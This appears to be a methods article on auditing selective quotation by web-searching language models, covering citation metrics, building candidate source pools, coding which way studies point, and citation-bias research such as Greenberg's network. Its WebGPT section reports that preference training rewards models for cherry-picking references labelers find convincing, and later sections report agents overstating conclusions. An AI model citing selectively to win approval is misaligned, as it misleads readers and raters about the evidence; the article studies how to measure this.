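# Measuring selective quotation when language models argue from sources

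## What selective quotation is and why citation checks miss it

Selective quotation, or cherry-picking, means presenting real sources, or real parts of a source, that favour a conclusion while leaving out relevant ones that do not. Scholars have long complained of it in each other's papers. It now matters for large language models too, because many of them answer questions by searching the web and citing what they find.

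In a hypothetical case, someone asks a model a yes-or-no question on which there are 20 eligible studies, ten supporting yes and ten supporting no. The model opens 12 of them, eight supporting yes and four supporting no, then argues for yes, citing six. All six exist and report what the answer attributes to them, but they all support yes. A reader who follows every link will find no error, and will probably think the studies agree.

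### How a cited answer comes about

Most answers of this sort come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model fetches documents and then writes an answer based on them. A deep research agent searches in several rounds, reads documents and writes a long cited report. WebGPT, an early system, was a version of the GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained in 2021 to use a text-only browser. *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, lists every command it could issue. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, by Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers more recent systems, analysing 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Together, the two papers describe roughly six steps in producing an answer, and contrary evidence can drop out at each.

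1. The model writes a search query. "Benefits of X" and "X trial no effect" will bring up different pages. Amani and colleagues found that the words of a first query come mostly from the user's conversation, while later queries take more of their words from earlier results, so an initial lean could feed on itself.

2. A search engine ranks pages and returns the top few, on average about five per query on DeepSeek and 14 on ChatGPT. The engines also favour different sites. Reddit and YouTube dominate the results on ChatGPT and Grok and are absent from Claude's.

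3. The model opens some of the results. It need not open everything it cites: in tests by Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

4. The model stops searching. WebGPT stopped when it issued a command to end, or when it reached a limit on the number of actions or on the total length of its references. A contrary study one search further on would never have come up.

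5. The model chooses what to cite. Across the four platforms, the share of returned pages that ended up as citations ran from 1.8% on Grok to 34.1% on DeepSeek.

6. The model chooses what to quote. WebGPT did this while browsing, and then wrote its answer from the question and the saved extracts alone. If a caveat stood two paragraphs below the extract, it was gone by the time of writing.

In the invented example, six of the ten contrary studies dropped out during the first four steps. The model opened the other four but did not cite them. Those four omissions seem harder to excuse, but a low citation rate does not by itself indicate bias. ChatGPT collected about 43 pages per prompt, far more than a readable answer could cite.

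### What counts as selective quotation

People who study scholarly literature use two narrower terms. Selective citation means citing some eligible sources more than others because of any of their characteristics. For example, *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, a study of research on swimming pools and childhood asthma, considered each article's conclusions, sample size, quality, language and funding, as well as its journal's standing and its authors' gender. Citation bias is selective citation that depends on what the source found or concluded. Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017) also use the term this way in *Scientific Citations Favor Positive Results*. The medical researcher Peter Gøtzsche called the same thing "reference bias" in 1987, but later wrote in *Citation bias* that the newer name is better.

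If the six studies cited in the example are also the six largest, the model may have picked them for their size. That would be selective citation without citation bias, but the answer would mislead its reader just as much. To show selective quotation, an evaluator only needs to show that relevant contrary evidence existed and that the answer left it out. Showing citation bias takes more evidence because it is a claim about why the answer left the evidence out.

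Selective quotation is easy to confuse with two better-known faults. A model can invent a source, though this has become fairly rare, and Amani and colleagues put invented citations at 1–2%. A model can also cite a real page that does not support its statement. A checker can find either fault using only the answer and the cited pages, but proving selective quotation requires documents that the answer does not mention.

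An answer can leave sources out for brevity and still be honest, since nobody can cite everything. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (2019), the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop explains why people judge omissions from a review leniently: journals limit the length of reference lists, a selective account is easier to read, and even a diligent scholar couldn't read all the literature. An answer to the invented question could cite just two studies, one from each side, and be fair if it called the evidence split.

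A one-sided answer can also be fair when the literature is one-sided. Gøtzsche had to allow for this when he examined the reference lists of 111 articles on drug trials in rheumatoid arthritis. According to Catalog of Bias' *One-sided reference bias*, the selection of references favoured positive results in 44 of the articles and negative results in 22. Another 35 could not be used in the analysis because all the available references gave the same outcome, which left no selection to measure.

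### Citation precision and citation recall

The standard measures of citation quality, citation recall and citation precision, come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). The method splits an answer into statements. Citation recall is the share of statements about the outside world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Both measures are needed because an answer that cited the entire web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

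Take an answer with four statements and five citations. The citations fully support three of the statements, and four of the five citations support the statement they follow. Then:

- citation recall = 3/4 = 75%
- citation precision = 4/5 = 80%

Now take the invented answer, and say that it has three sentences with two citations each. Every study reports what its sentence says.

- citation recall = 3/3 = 100%
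- citation precision = 6/6 = 100%

A fairer version would add a fourth sentence saying that other studies found the opposite, and cite the four contrary studies that the model had opened. This version scores 4/4 and 10/10, so it ties with the misleading one. Mentioning contrary evidence clumsily could even lower the score. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, a page that contradicts a statement gives it no support, so if the original answer attached one contrary study to a sentence arguing for yes, its precision would fall to 6/7, or 86%. A developer who trained a model on these scores alone would give it no reason to look for contrary evidence, and a slight reason not to cite that evidence beside its claims.

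If the answer said that "most studies" favour yes, a strict judge could object that none of the six citations shows what most studies found. But the answer can mislead without making that claim, by reporting one supporting result after another.

Automation has not changed this. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training deep research agents, includes the instructions for its LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's output. When the judge labels whether an uncited sentence needs a citation, it receives the question, the answer and the sentence. When it scores precision, it receives the question, the statement and the cited snippets. Neither input includes the uncited documents, so the judge could detect their absence only if it had already learned the literature in training.

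### Citation support in 2026

Ordinary citation checks are still useful because systems still often fail them. In the 2023 audit, Liu and colleagues had people assess four search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) on 1,450 queries. Average citation recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%.

More recent figures vary widely with the questions and the judge. Two audits from 2026 cover Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, extracted 98,020 claims and found 89.0% of them consistent with the cited pages. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used health questions and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements, after correcting for an overly strict classifier (the raw result was 47.1%). They also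 found that 20.8% of statements asserted a fact without citing anything. Much of the gap between the two audits is probably due to their methods. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, with sport the largest category, and compared each claim with every page the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues used longer and harder questions, and a different judge.

Deep research agents do no better. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, now about a generation old, in *Cited but Not Verified*. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. More searching lowered the share of supported claims, from 79% at two tool calls (single uses of the search tools) to 17% at 150 with GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% with Claude Opus 4.6.

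Even if developers raised all these numbers to 100%, the invented answer would still pass, because it already scores 100%. Some labels in these studies can seem to measure selective quotation when they don't. Xu and colleagues classed 7.0% of claims as "omitted", which means that the cited pages do not address the claim, not that the answer left out contrary sources. Their label "ambiguous", at 1.4%, comes closer because it marks claims on which the cited pages conflict, but a conflict can only appear there if the answer cites both sides.

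Agnoli and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that citation support and omission are separate problems. They graded the overviews against physician-written lists of what a good answer should contain. How well the citations supported an overview was unrelated to its accuracy and completeness (rank correlation 0.01), and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost, and stated errors for 11%. These figures do not measure suppressed studies, because the missing content was whatever the physicians expected in a good answer. They do suggest that omission can be the larger fault in an answer, regardless of its citation scores.

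Singha Roy and colleagues get closer to the problem by measuring what they call smoothing, in which a report draws a conclusion that some of its evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For each main claim, one agent searches all the documents cited in the report for supporting evidence, and a second "skeptic" agent searches them for anything that limits or contradicts the claim. A judge then scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the researchers regard scores of 3 or above as materially misleading. Depending on the set of questions, 23–32% of claims from two GPT-5.6 systems scored 3 or above, compared with 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research.

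These rates are high, and claim-by-claim checks tend to miss this fault because each smoothed claim has some support. Yet the skeptic agent searches only the cited documents. On the invented answer, it would read the six supporting studies and perhaps find a few caveats, but it would miss the ten contrary studies.

### Why selection can happen, with or without intent

The WebGPT project gave a reason to expect training itself to produce this kind of selection. OpenAI had people compare pairs of answers, each with its references, and trained a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. The best version of WebGPT then produced 64 answers to a question and kept the one with the highest predicted preference. The answers included references so that labelers could judge accuracy from the quoted passages without researching each topic themselves.

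That convenience is also the weakness, because independent research would have exposed a missing study. A labeler who sees only six good references has little reason to mark the answer down. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when these do not reflect a fair assessment of the evidence. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions. In its public announcement, OpenAI concluded that citing sources would eventually not be enough for evaluating factual accuracy. It hoped to address this with debate, in which developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

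The argument about incentives seems sound, but there was little evidence for it in 2021. Nakano and colleagues had noticed that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question and seemed to follow the question's stance. Cherry-picking would explain this, but so would searching for whatever the question mentions. Telling the two explanations apart requires experiments that vary the question while holding the evidence fixed.

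Selection also doesn't require a wish to persuade. Bishop studies genetic effects on children's language problems, and in her talks she used to cite three twin studies that had all found a strong genetic component. In 2005 another twin study found very different results. When one twin had a language disorder the other often did not, and it made no difference whether the twins were identical. Bishop had collaborated with the researchers and knew the findings well, but she left the study out of her talks for a year or two without realising it. She attributes this to having formed a clear view and having trouble remembering results that disagreed with it. She cites Greenberg's network analysis of papers on a muscle disease as an example of the same bias across a whole field.

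Bishop's audiences could have looked up all three studies and found that she had described them correctly. She says of literature reviews that even a careful reader who checks the cited work is unlikely to find the relevant studies that the author left out. She discovered her own omission only when she checked the literature again to write a review.

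## Listing what could have been cited and which way each source points

An evaluator who audits a language model for omissions has to go back to the literature, as Bishop did, and search it for each test question, preferably before seeing the answer. This search produces a candidate pool, which is the set of sources the model could have cited on a question, fixed before the test. The evaluator then scores each source for which way it points. The evaluator can also be selective in both steps. For example, someone who reads the answer first, distrusts it and looks for studies against it will usually find a few.

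Most of the safeguards come from systematic reviews, which use explicit methods to find and combine the studies on a clearly stated question. PRISMA 2020 is a checklist of 27 things that such a review should report, and *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) gives the reason for each. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of health care, also has rules for conducting them, including the four in *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)*. The nearest precedent is *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, because Duyx and colleagues had to list the articles on a question before they could check which ones other articles had cited.

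### Building a candidate pool

The evaluator first writes the claim as a sentence that a study could support or contradict, such as "regular use of X raises the risk of Y in children", and then sets rules for which sources are eligible. Page and colleagues ask reviewers to state which populations, treatments, comparisons, outcomes, study designs, languages and publication years count, and whether unpublished manuscripts are eligible. Duyx and colleagues wrote a protocol, stored it in an online repository before the analysis, and later listed their departures from it. Their broad eligibility rule admitted any article that gave data or made a statement on whether swimming in indoor chlorinated pools is linked to childhood asthma, so commentaries counted as well as studies. Web-searching models also cite commentary, so a broad rule probably suits them, as long as the evaluator records which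 sources are primary studies.

A selection rule can bias the pool of sources even if it doesn't mention results. For example, Cochrane forbids leaving out a study for having no usable figures if it measured the outcome, because what researchers find sometimes leads them to report an outcome poorly. Page and colleagues want reviewers to distinguish studies that never measured an outcome from those that measured it but didn't report it. They advise against the phrase "no relevant outcome data" because it could mean either.

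The evaluator then searches without using the model under test, its queries or its citations. For a systematic review, Page and colleagues ask for the name of every database, the date of the last search and the full search strategy, line by line. They also describe how one review team tested its search. The team drafted its strategy using words from the titles, abstracts and index terms of five studies it already knew to be relevant. It then checked whether the finished search found those five and three others from earlier reviews, and the search found all eight. An evaluator could likewise hold back a few known contrary studies and check whether the search finds them.

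Most of what a search returns will be irrelevant. Cochrane requires at least two people to judge eligibility independently, from full texts where possible, and to agree in advance on how to settle disputes. In a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, which *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* summarises, people screening abstracts alone missed 13% of relevant studies on average, and pairs missed 3%. At those rates, one screener would miss two or three of the 20 eligible studies in the invented example, while a pair would usually miss one or none. An earlier review of single screening, which *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* uses for comparison, found a median loss of 5% across projects, with a range from 0 to 58%.

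An audit of omissions is especially vulnerable to mistakes in screening, because the evaluator cannot count a study as omitted if it never entered the pool. Losing studies at random shrinks the pool but leaves its balance roughly the same, while the balance shifts if screeners are quicker to reject studies with dull or negative results. It also seems wise to hide the model's answer from the screeners, who might otherwise be more likely to include studies that the model left out.

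### Counting studies once

Page and colleagues distinguish a record (a title or abstract in a database), a report (a document such as a paper, conference abstract or register entry) and a study (the investigation itself). One study can have many reports. Cochrane treats the study as the unit of interest and says it is wrong to count several reports of one study as separate studies, though reviewers should keep the extra reports for the details they contain.

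Two trials of the antidepressant duloxetine appeared in 44 and 36 publications, according to *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*. If an evaluator counted publications, those two trials would outweigh everything else in a pool of ordinary size. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* recounts a case in which covert duplicate publication led a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of studies) to overestimate a treatment's benefit by 23%. Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, considers double counting a more serious problem for meta-analysis than missing studies.

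Duplicates often have different titles and first authors, so matching on those will not catch them all. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* suggests comparing trial registration numbers, recruitment periods, sample sizes, eligibility criteria, treatment protocols and author lists. On the web, an evaluator would also want to group press releases and news stories with the study they describe. If a model cites a trial, its press release and a newspaper article about it, all three citations rest on the same study.

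Merging is harder when one report covers several studies. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* examined 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of these, 32 had no article of their own, and 23 of the 32 appeared only in publications that pooled several trials. Trials without positive results often ended up there, whereas 96.3% of positive trials had their own article. Only 5% of the pooled publications reached a negative conclusion, always about safety. For trials that appeared only in pooled publications, the individual result on the original question (whether the drug beat a placebo) was available in only 22% of cases. A trial can therefore belong on the list of citable sources even though no document shows its contrary result. The evaluator should mark such trials, because a model can't be expected to cite a result that was never published.

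### What the model could have reached

The last step is to remove whatever the model had no chance of citing. Duyx and colleagues treated an article as citable only if it had come out before the citing article was submitted. Where a journal gave no submission date, they assumed one seven months before publication. For a model with web search, the cut-off is the time of the search. Access is harder to determine, because paywalls, languages, sites that block automated visitors and gaps in the search tool's index can all keep the model from reaching a study.

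It is better to list all the relevant sources before narrowing them to those the model could reach, and to keep both lists. The full list matters because a reader who never hears of a contrary study is equally misled whether the model ignored it or could not open it. But only the sources the model could reach are relevant to judging how it chose.

Sometimes the evaluator cannot read the blocked sources either, and so does not know which way they point. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for a related problem, in which an agent has no chance of opening some of the documents. Evidence direction runs from -1 (contrary) to +1 (supporting). If a share ρ of the pool is unreachable and the reachable part averages m, the whole pool's average lies between (1 - ρ)m - ρ and (1 - ρ)m + ρ.

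Suppose that four of the ten contrary studies in the invented example sit behind a paywall that nobody can pass. The other 16 studies (ten supporting, six contrary) average 4/16 = 0.25, and ρ is 4/20 = 0.2. The bounds are:

- lowest: 0.8 × 0.25 - 0.2 = 0
- highest: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.4

The true average, 0, is at the bottom of the range because all the hidden studies were contrary. The range is always 2ρ wide, so it soon becomes too wide to be useful as ρ grows. In one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations, only 3.6% of documents were reachable on average. The bounds contained the true value in all 16,000 cases, but they must have covered about 96% of the scale.

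### Keeping a record of exclusions

Reviewers show how they got from a search to a final list in a flow diagram. Page and colleagues quote a review that found 1,333 records, screened 1,092 after removing duplicates, read 34 documents in full and included six. For the invented question, the record might read:

- records found: 640
- records left after removing duplicates: 480
- reports read in full: 50
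- eligible reports: 29
- studies described in those reports: 22
- studies published before the model's search: 20

The screeners rejected 21 of the 50 full reports, and a critic of the audit will want to know which. Cochrane requires reviewers to list the excluded studies that a reader might reasonably expect to find, with at least one explicit reason for each. Page and colleagues add that reviewers should state contentious exclusions clearly. If a model cites a study from outside the pool, an evaluator can also use this list to check whether the screeners rejected the study for a good reason, missed it, or never came across it.

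### Why reference lists make a poor pool

Collecting everything that a few recent papers on the question cite can produce a biased pool of sources. Duyx and colleagues decided against checking reference lists because doing so could over-represent cited articles. If scholars in the field neglect contrary studies, a pool built from their references will under-represent those studies, and the audit will measure the model against a standard that already contains the bias.

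If reference lists on the invented question contain nine of the ten supporting studies but only five of the ten contrary ones, the pool's average is (9 - 5)/14 = 0.29 instead of 0. The model's six supporting citations still average +1, so the gap between answer and pool falls from 1 to 0.71. A strong enough bias in the field would make the model look almost fair.

By contrast, Cochrane's standards require its own reviewers to check reference lists as well as search databases, according to *Conduct and reporting of citation searching in Cochrane systematic reviews*. This makes sense for reviewers, who want every relevant study however it turns up. But someone studying citation needs each source to have the same chance of entering the pool whether or not anyone has cited it.

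Relying on keyword searches instead of citations, however, introduces a different bias. *Searching for observational studies* compared a search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, with citation tracking on the link between depression and coronary heart disease. Citation tracking found more eligible articles, and they were less likely to report positive results. Of the eleven articles found only by tracking, nine were in PubMed but lacked the relevant index terms, probably because researchers who find no link between depression and heart disease write their abstracts about something else. A careful evaluator's keyword search could miss contrary studies for the same reason, and so could a model's.

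The citation tracking in that comparison started from an older review and collected the later papers that cited it. This forward tracking can find papers that nobody has cited, so it should largely avoid the objection to reference lists. It would still miss papers that don't cite the starting review, and the evidence for its value here is one case study with a handful of articles. It looks worthwhile as a supplement to a keyword search.

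### Ready-made pools

*MS2* (DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a systematic review takes one to two years. Few evaluators will build hundreds of source pools from scratch, so most tests will probably rely on collections that others made for other purposes.

MS2 is a dataset of about 20,000 medical reviews and the 470,000 studies they summarise, with a median of 17 studies per review. Xiao and colleagues drew fixed pools of studies from it, using 200 questions with a total of 3,169 studies for their main test. It is well suited to this because experts had already searched for evidence on each question and the studies often disagree.

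However, the lists in MS2 only approximate the studies that the reviewers included. DeYoung and colleagues took the papers that each review cited and kept those that appeared, mainly from database tags, to be clinical trials, cohort studies or other observational studies. The lists can therefore include a trial that a reviewer mentions only in the introduction, or omit an eligible study with a missing tag. MS2 is also built from reference lists, so the objection to them still applies. It is weaker here because a systematic reviewer is supposed to cite every eligible study, whatever it found.

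The studies are also old, with the median review dating from 2016 and the median study from 2007. A current model with open web access could reasonably cite newer trials that are not on the list. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by letting their agents search only the pool, so the agents could cite only listed sources, but this made the search less realistic. They describe the pool's average as a target for that pool alone, and make no claim about the open web or the right answer to the question.

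For questions outside medicine, *Seeing Things from a Different Angle* (Chen, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) provides PERSPECTRUM, a dataset built from three debating websites. It has 907 claims, such as "animals should have lawful rights", with short arguments for and against them and 8,092 paragraphs of evidence. The numbers of supporting and opposing arguments are nearly equal (2,627 and 2,468), which suits a test of whether a model favours one side when it has plenty of material for both. But this balance is probably due largely to the format of debating sites, which present a case for each side however strong it is. Chen and colleagues also say that their evidence is not exhaustive and that they did not screen the sources for credibility. A model that cites mostly one side may therefore have picked the better evidence.

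*PerSphere* (2024) is a smaller collection of the same kind. It draws on 185 articles from a website that pairs opposing claims, with two to four arguments for each claim and one evidence document per argument. Because each argument has only one document, it is easy to see which arguments a model missed. But in a real literature, several studies often support the same point, so leaving one out may do no harm.

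ConflictingQA is closer to what a search-based model retrieves in practice. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions. For each question, they wrote a statement for each answer ("aspartame is safe", "aspartame is harmful"), searched Google for both, and took the top 20 results for each. Two language models labelled each page's position, and the researchers kept only relevant pages on which the labels matched. The version for testing the Llama 2 chat model had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs, or about nine per question.

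Searching for both answers is good practice when building a pool, but it may help less than hoped because Wan and colleagues found that the two searches returned many of the same pages. Their filters also cause problems for an audit of omissions. Requiring two labellers to agree tends to remove pages that argue both ways. The researchers also dropped any paragraph from which the model under test drew a different answer than the labellers had. That filter suited their study of what kinds of text persuade a model, but it makes the pool depend on the model, so an evaluator who reuses the data to measure omission should skip it.

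The easiest pool to collect is the system's own retrieval log, which records what it searched for, received and opened. The log is stronger evidence about the model's choices than any outside list, because nobody can object that the model didn't know of the four contrary studies it had opened. But the log's contents depend on the model's own queries. The opened studies average (8 - 4)/12 = 0.33, so an evaluator who used them as the whole pool would conclude that the evidence leaned towards yes. The evaluator therefore also needs a pool collected independently of the model's searches.

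| Pool | Good for finding out | Cannot tell you |
|---|---|---|
| MS2 | Whether a model's choice is lopsided compared with the studies in a medical review | Whether it neglects recent studies, or ones the reviewers missed |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether a model favours a side when both have similar amounts of material | Which side has the better evidence |
| ConflictingQA | How a model chooses among ordinary web pages that disagree | How common each answer is on the web, or how the model treats mixed pages |
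| Retrieval log | Which sources the model passed over after finding them | What the model never found |

### Deciding which way a source points

Once the pool is fixed, coders label each source as supporting the claim, opposing it, mixed, or irrelevant. Mixed sources score 0 and count towards the average, but irrelevant sources should be left out. If an answer cites six supporting studies and six pages of background, scoring the background pages 0 lowers the answer's average from +1 to +0.5 and makes it look half as one-sided as it is.

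Real pages can be hard to classify as supporting or opposing a claim. For example, Wan and colleagues list a news report as evidence against a link between aspartame and cancer, but a human coder could easily call it mixed. The report says that the World Health Organization's cancer agency was about to list aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It quotes industry bodies that object to the listing, and says that regulators have authorised the sweetener. It also describes a French study of 100,000 adults that found a slightly higher cancer risk among people who consumed more artificial sweeteners.

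The coding rules should specify how to score null results before anyone scores a study. A trial that finds no significant effect counts against the claim "X raises Y", but it doesn't show that X lowers Y. Duyx and colleagues scored a study as negative if it found no significant positive relationship between swimming and asthma, which puts null results on the contrary side. Other schemes score them as 0. If the ten contrary studies in the invented example are all null results, scoring them as -1 brings the pool's average to 0. Scoring them as 0 leaves the average at +0.5, which shrinks the gap between the pool and the cited studies from 1 to 0.5 even though the answer is the same. For a claim that something has an effect, counting an informative null result as contrary seems right.

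The score can also reflect how firmly a source takes a side. Chen and colleagues gave their raters five options: support, mildly support, oppose, mildly oppose, and not a valid perspective. The mild grades were for conditional or hedged arguments, and an evaluator could score mild support at +0.5 and mild opposition at -0.5. Firmness is separate from the quality of the study, since researchers can state a firm conclusion on the basis of 12 patients. Quality weights are best kept separate from direction so that a reader of the audit can see what each contributes.

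A long document may also contain arguments on both sides. In PERSPECTRUM, one evidence paragraph can back several arguments about the same claim. Xiao and colleagues scored each link between a paragraph and an argument +1 if the argument supported the claim and -1 if it opposed it, then averaged the scores for each paragraph. A paragraph with two supporting links and one opposing link would score (1 + 1 - 1)/3 = 0.33. Each paragraph still counts only once in the pool.

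### When the authors' conclusion and the data disagree

The conclusion a study's authors state can differ from what their results suggest, so Duyx and colleagues coded both. They took the authors' conclusion from the abstract or discussion. They took the data-based conclusion from the results alone, counting a study as positive if it reported a statistically significant link between swimming in chlorinated water and asthma.

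Researchers had measured asthma in different ways, so the coders ranked the measures from most to least valid: a doctor's assessment, the participants' own assessment, symptoms, lung tests, and blood tests for leaky lungs. If a study's measures disagreed, the coders classified the study by the most valid one. For example, they would count a study as negative if blood tests showed a link but doctors' assessments did not.

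The two codings gave quite different results. Coded by their authors' conclusions, 16 of the 36 articles supported the link, ten did not, and ten were mixed or unclear. Coded by their data, only six of the 22 empirical articles supported it and 16 did not. The other 14 articles were reviews and commentaries with no data to code. Authors had interpreted 40% of the negative results as positive and none of the positive results as negative.

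Some of this may be wishful reading by the authors, but the coding rule also contributes. A study with too few children can miss statistical significance even if the link is real, and its authors might fairly point to the effect size or to earlier research. They might also think that blood tests reveal damage before a doctor would see it. The data-based rule is easier to apply consistently and prevents authors from deciding how their own work counts, but it still depends on a judgment about which outcome matters and what counts as a positive result.

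Both codings are useful for auditing a language model. A model that reads abstracts and search snippets mostly encounters the authors' conclusions, so those are the better guide to whether it chose sources by what they appeared to show. The data-based coding is more relevant to whether a reader came away with a false picture of the evidence. If four of the six studies cited in the invented answer had positive abstracts but null results, the cited set would average +1 by authors' conclusions and (2 - 4)/6 = -0.33 by the data, with null results counted as contrary. The answer would then support yes with evidence that mostly points to no.

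### The MS2 score

Coding by hand is slow, and MS2 comes with machine-made labels. For each pairing of a treatment and an outcome, a classifier estimates the probability that the study found a significant increase in the outcome, no significant difference, or a significant decrease. Xiao and colleagues turned these into one number:

score = probability of a significant increase - probability of a significant decrease

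Here are four invented studies:

| Study | Increase | No difference | Decrease | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.75 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | -0.50 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 |

Their average is 0.25/4, or about 0.06.

Studies C and D get the same score for different reasons. The classifier assigns a high probability to C having found no difference, but is uncertain which way D points. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a zero can arise either way. An evaluator who keeps the middle probability can tell the two apart, and could then count C as a null result and send D to a human.

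The sign of the score also shows whether the outcome increased or decreased, regardless of the claim. A drug that increases deaths scores +1 on mortality, just as a drug that increases survival scores +1 on survival. If the claim is that a treatment reduces pain, the evaluator has to reverse every sign so that positive scores support the claim. The size of the score mostly reflects how sure the classifier is, rather than the size of the effect or the quality of the study, so a small trial with a blunt abstract could outscore a large one with careful wording.

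About 61% of the labels for individual studies in MS2 are "no difference", which puts many scores close to zero. DeYoung and colleagues also compared the studies' labels with those of the reviews that cite them, and only 53.8% matched. They take this as a sign of how often medical evidence conflicts. They also say that mistakes accumulate as the software finds the treatment, finds the outcome and then predicts the direction, so some of the mismatch is probably error. Either way, studies that disagree with a review's conclusion are common in this dataset, and an evaluator should expect honest summaries to conflict with many of their sources.

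### Checking that coders agree

Two people should code direction independently, for the same reason that two people should screen. The simplest check is the share of sources on which they agree, but coders would agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose that two coders label the 20 studies in the invented example. Both call nine studies supporting and another eight contrary, and they disagree on three. The first coder's totals are ten supporting and ten contrary, and the second's are 11 and nine. Then:

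- observed agreement = 17/20 = 0.85
- chance agreement = (0.50 × 0.55) + (0.50 × 0.45) = 0.50
- kappa = (0.85 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.70

In a one-sided literature, the first coder might call 18 of 20 studies supporting and the second 17, with the two again disagreeing on three. Observed agreement would still be 0.85, but chance agreement would rise to (0.90 × 0.85) + (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.78, and kappa would fall to 0.32. The first coder would have found two contrary studies and the second three, with only one in common. An audit of omissions depends on those few studies, and the 85% figure would hide how little the coders agreed on which ones were contrary.

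People seem able to code direction fairly well. DeYoung and colleagues had two annotators label the main finding of medical summaries as an increase, no change, a decrease or insufficient evidence, with a fifth label for unusable text. They agreed on 86% of 50 reviews, with a kappa of 0.76. Full papers with several outcomes would probably be harder to code than these short summaries. Deciding which sources are eligible may be harder still, since kappa was only 0.55 when annotators for the same project judged whether a review was suitable for the dataset.

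In the study by Duyx and colleagues, two people extracted the data and agreed on every case after a meeting. This is a sound way to reach final labels, but it doesn't show how often the two agreed beforehand, so it is better to calculate kappa before the meeting.

When coders in an audit of omissions disagree about which way a source points, a third coder should settle the dispute and the source should stay in the pool. Chen and colleagues used three raters per argument and discarded arguments on which the raters agreed too little. The remaining labels were good, and 94% of a sample of 328 matched the labels two of the researchers agreed on. But discarding disputes removes the sources that are hardest to classify, many of which will be studies with mixed results or heavy caveats. The audit should keep these studies because a model that leaves them all out is still omitting evidence.

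## Comparing cited with uncited sources: methods from citation analysis

Once the pool is fixed and each source is scored for direction, the evaluator can check whether an answer cites supporting sources more often than contrary ones. Medical researchers have checked for this in each other's papers since the 1980s. Some counted citations, while others used regression to test whether a study's conclusion still predicted whether it was cited after controlling for its size, design and authors. Both methods also work for language models. Models are easier to study in one respect, because an evaluator can ask a model the same question many times but can't have a scholar write the same paper again.

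### Greenberg's citation network

The network analysis that Bishop cites concerns inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers claim that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this claim, along with the 675 citations attached to their statements about it. He labelled 636 supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical.

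Few of the papers had looked for the protein in patients' muscle. Greenberg compared four that supported the claim with six whose data weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received 6%, or about two each. Three of the critical papers, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients between them. Of these patients, 28 had no affected fibres and the other seven had at most five, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

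The laboratory's reputation doesn't seem to explain the citation gap. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, but so did two of the six critical ones. That laboratory never cited one of its own critical papers, though it made 104 citations about beta amyloid to other papers with primary data. Quality doesn't obviously explain the gap either, because the supportive papers did not report how many fibres were affected. But ten papers are too few to rule out every other explanation.

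Greenberg distinguished citation bias from three other faults:

- Diversion means citing a paper but changing its meaning. One of the critical papers found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 chains of supportive citations.
- Amplification means backing a claim with papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews, so that support grows without new evidence. Of all the citation chains in the network, 63% ran through a single review.
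- Invention means creating a fact through citation. Some papers stated as fact that beta amyloid appears before other damage, and cited papers that had only suggested it. Nine of the 37 citations for this idea led to papers with no statement about the order of events.

An ordinary citation check should catch most diversion and invention, because the cited page doesn't support the sentence. But it will miss amplification whenever the cited review repeats the claim.

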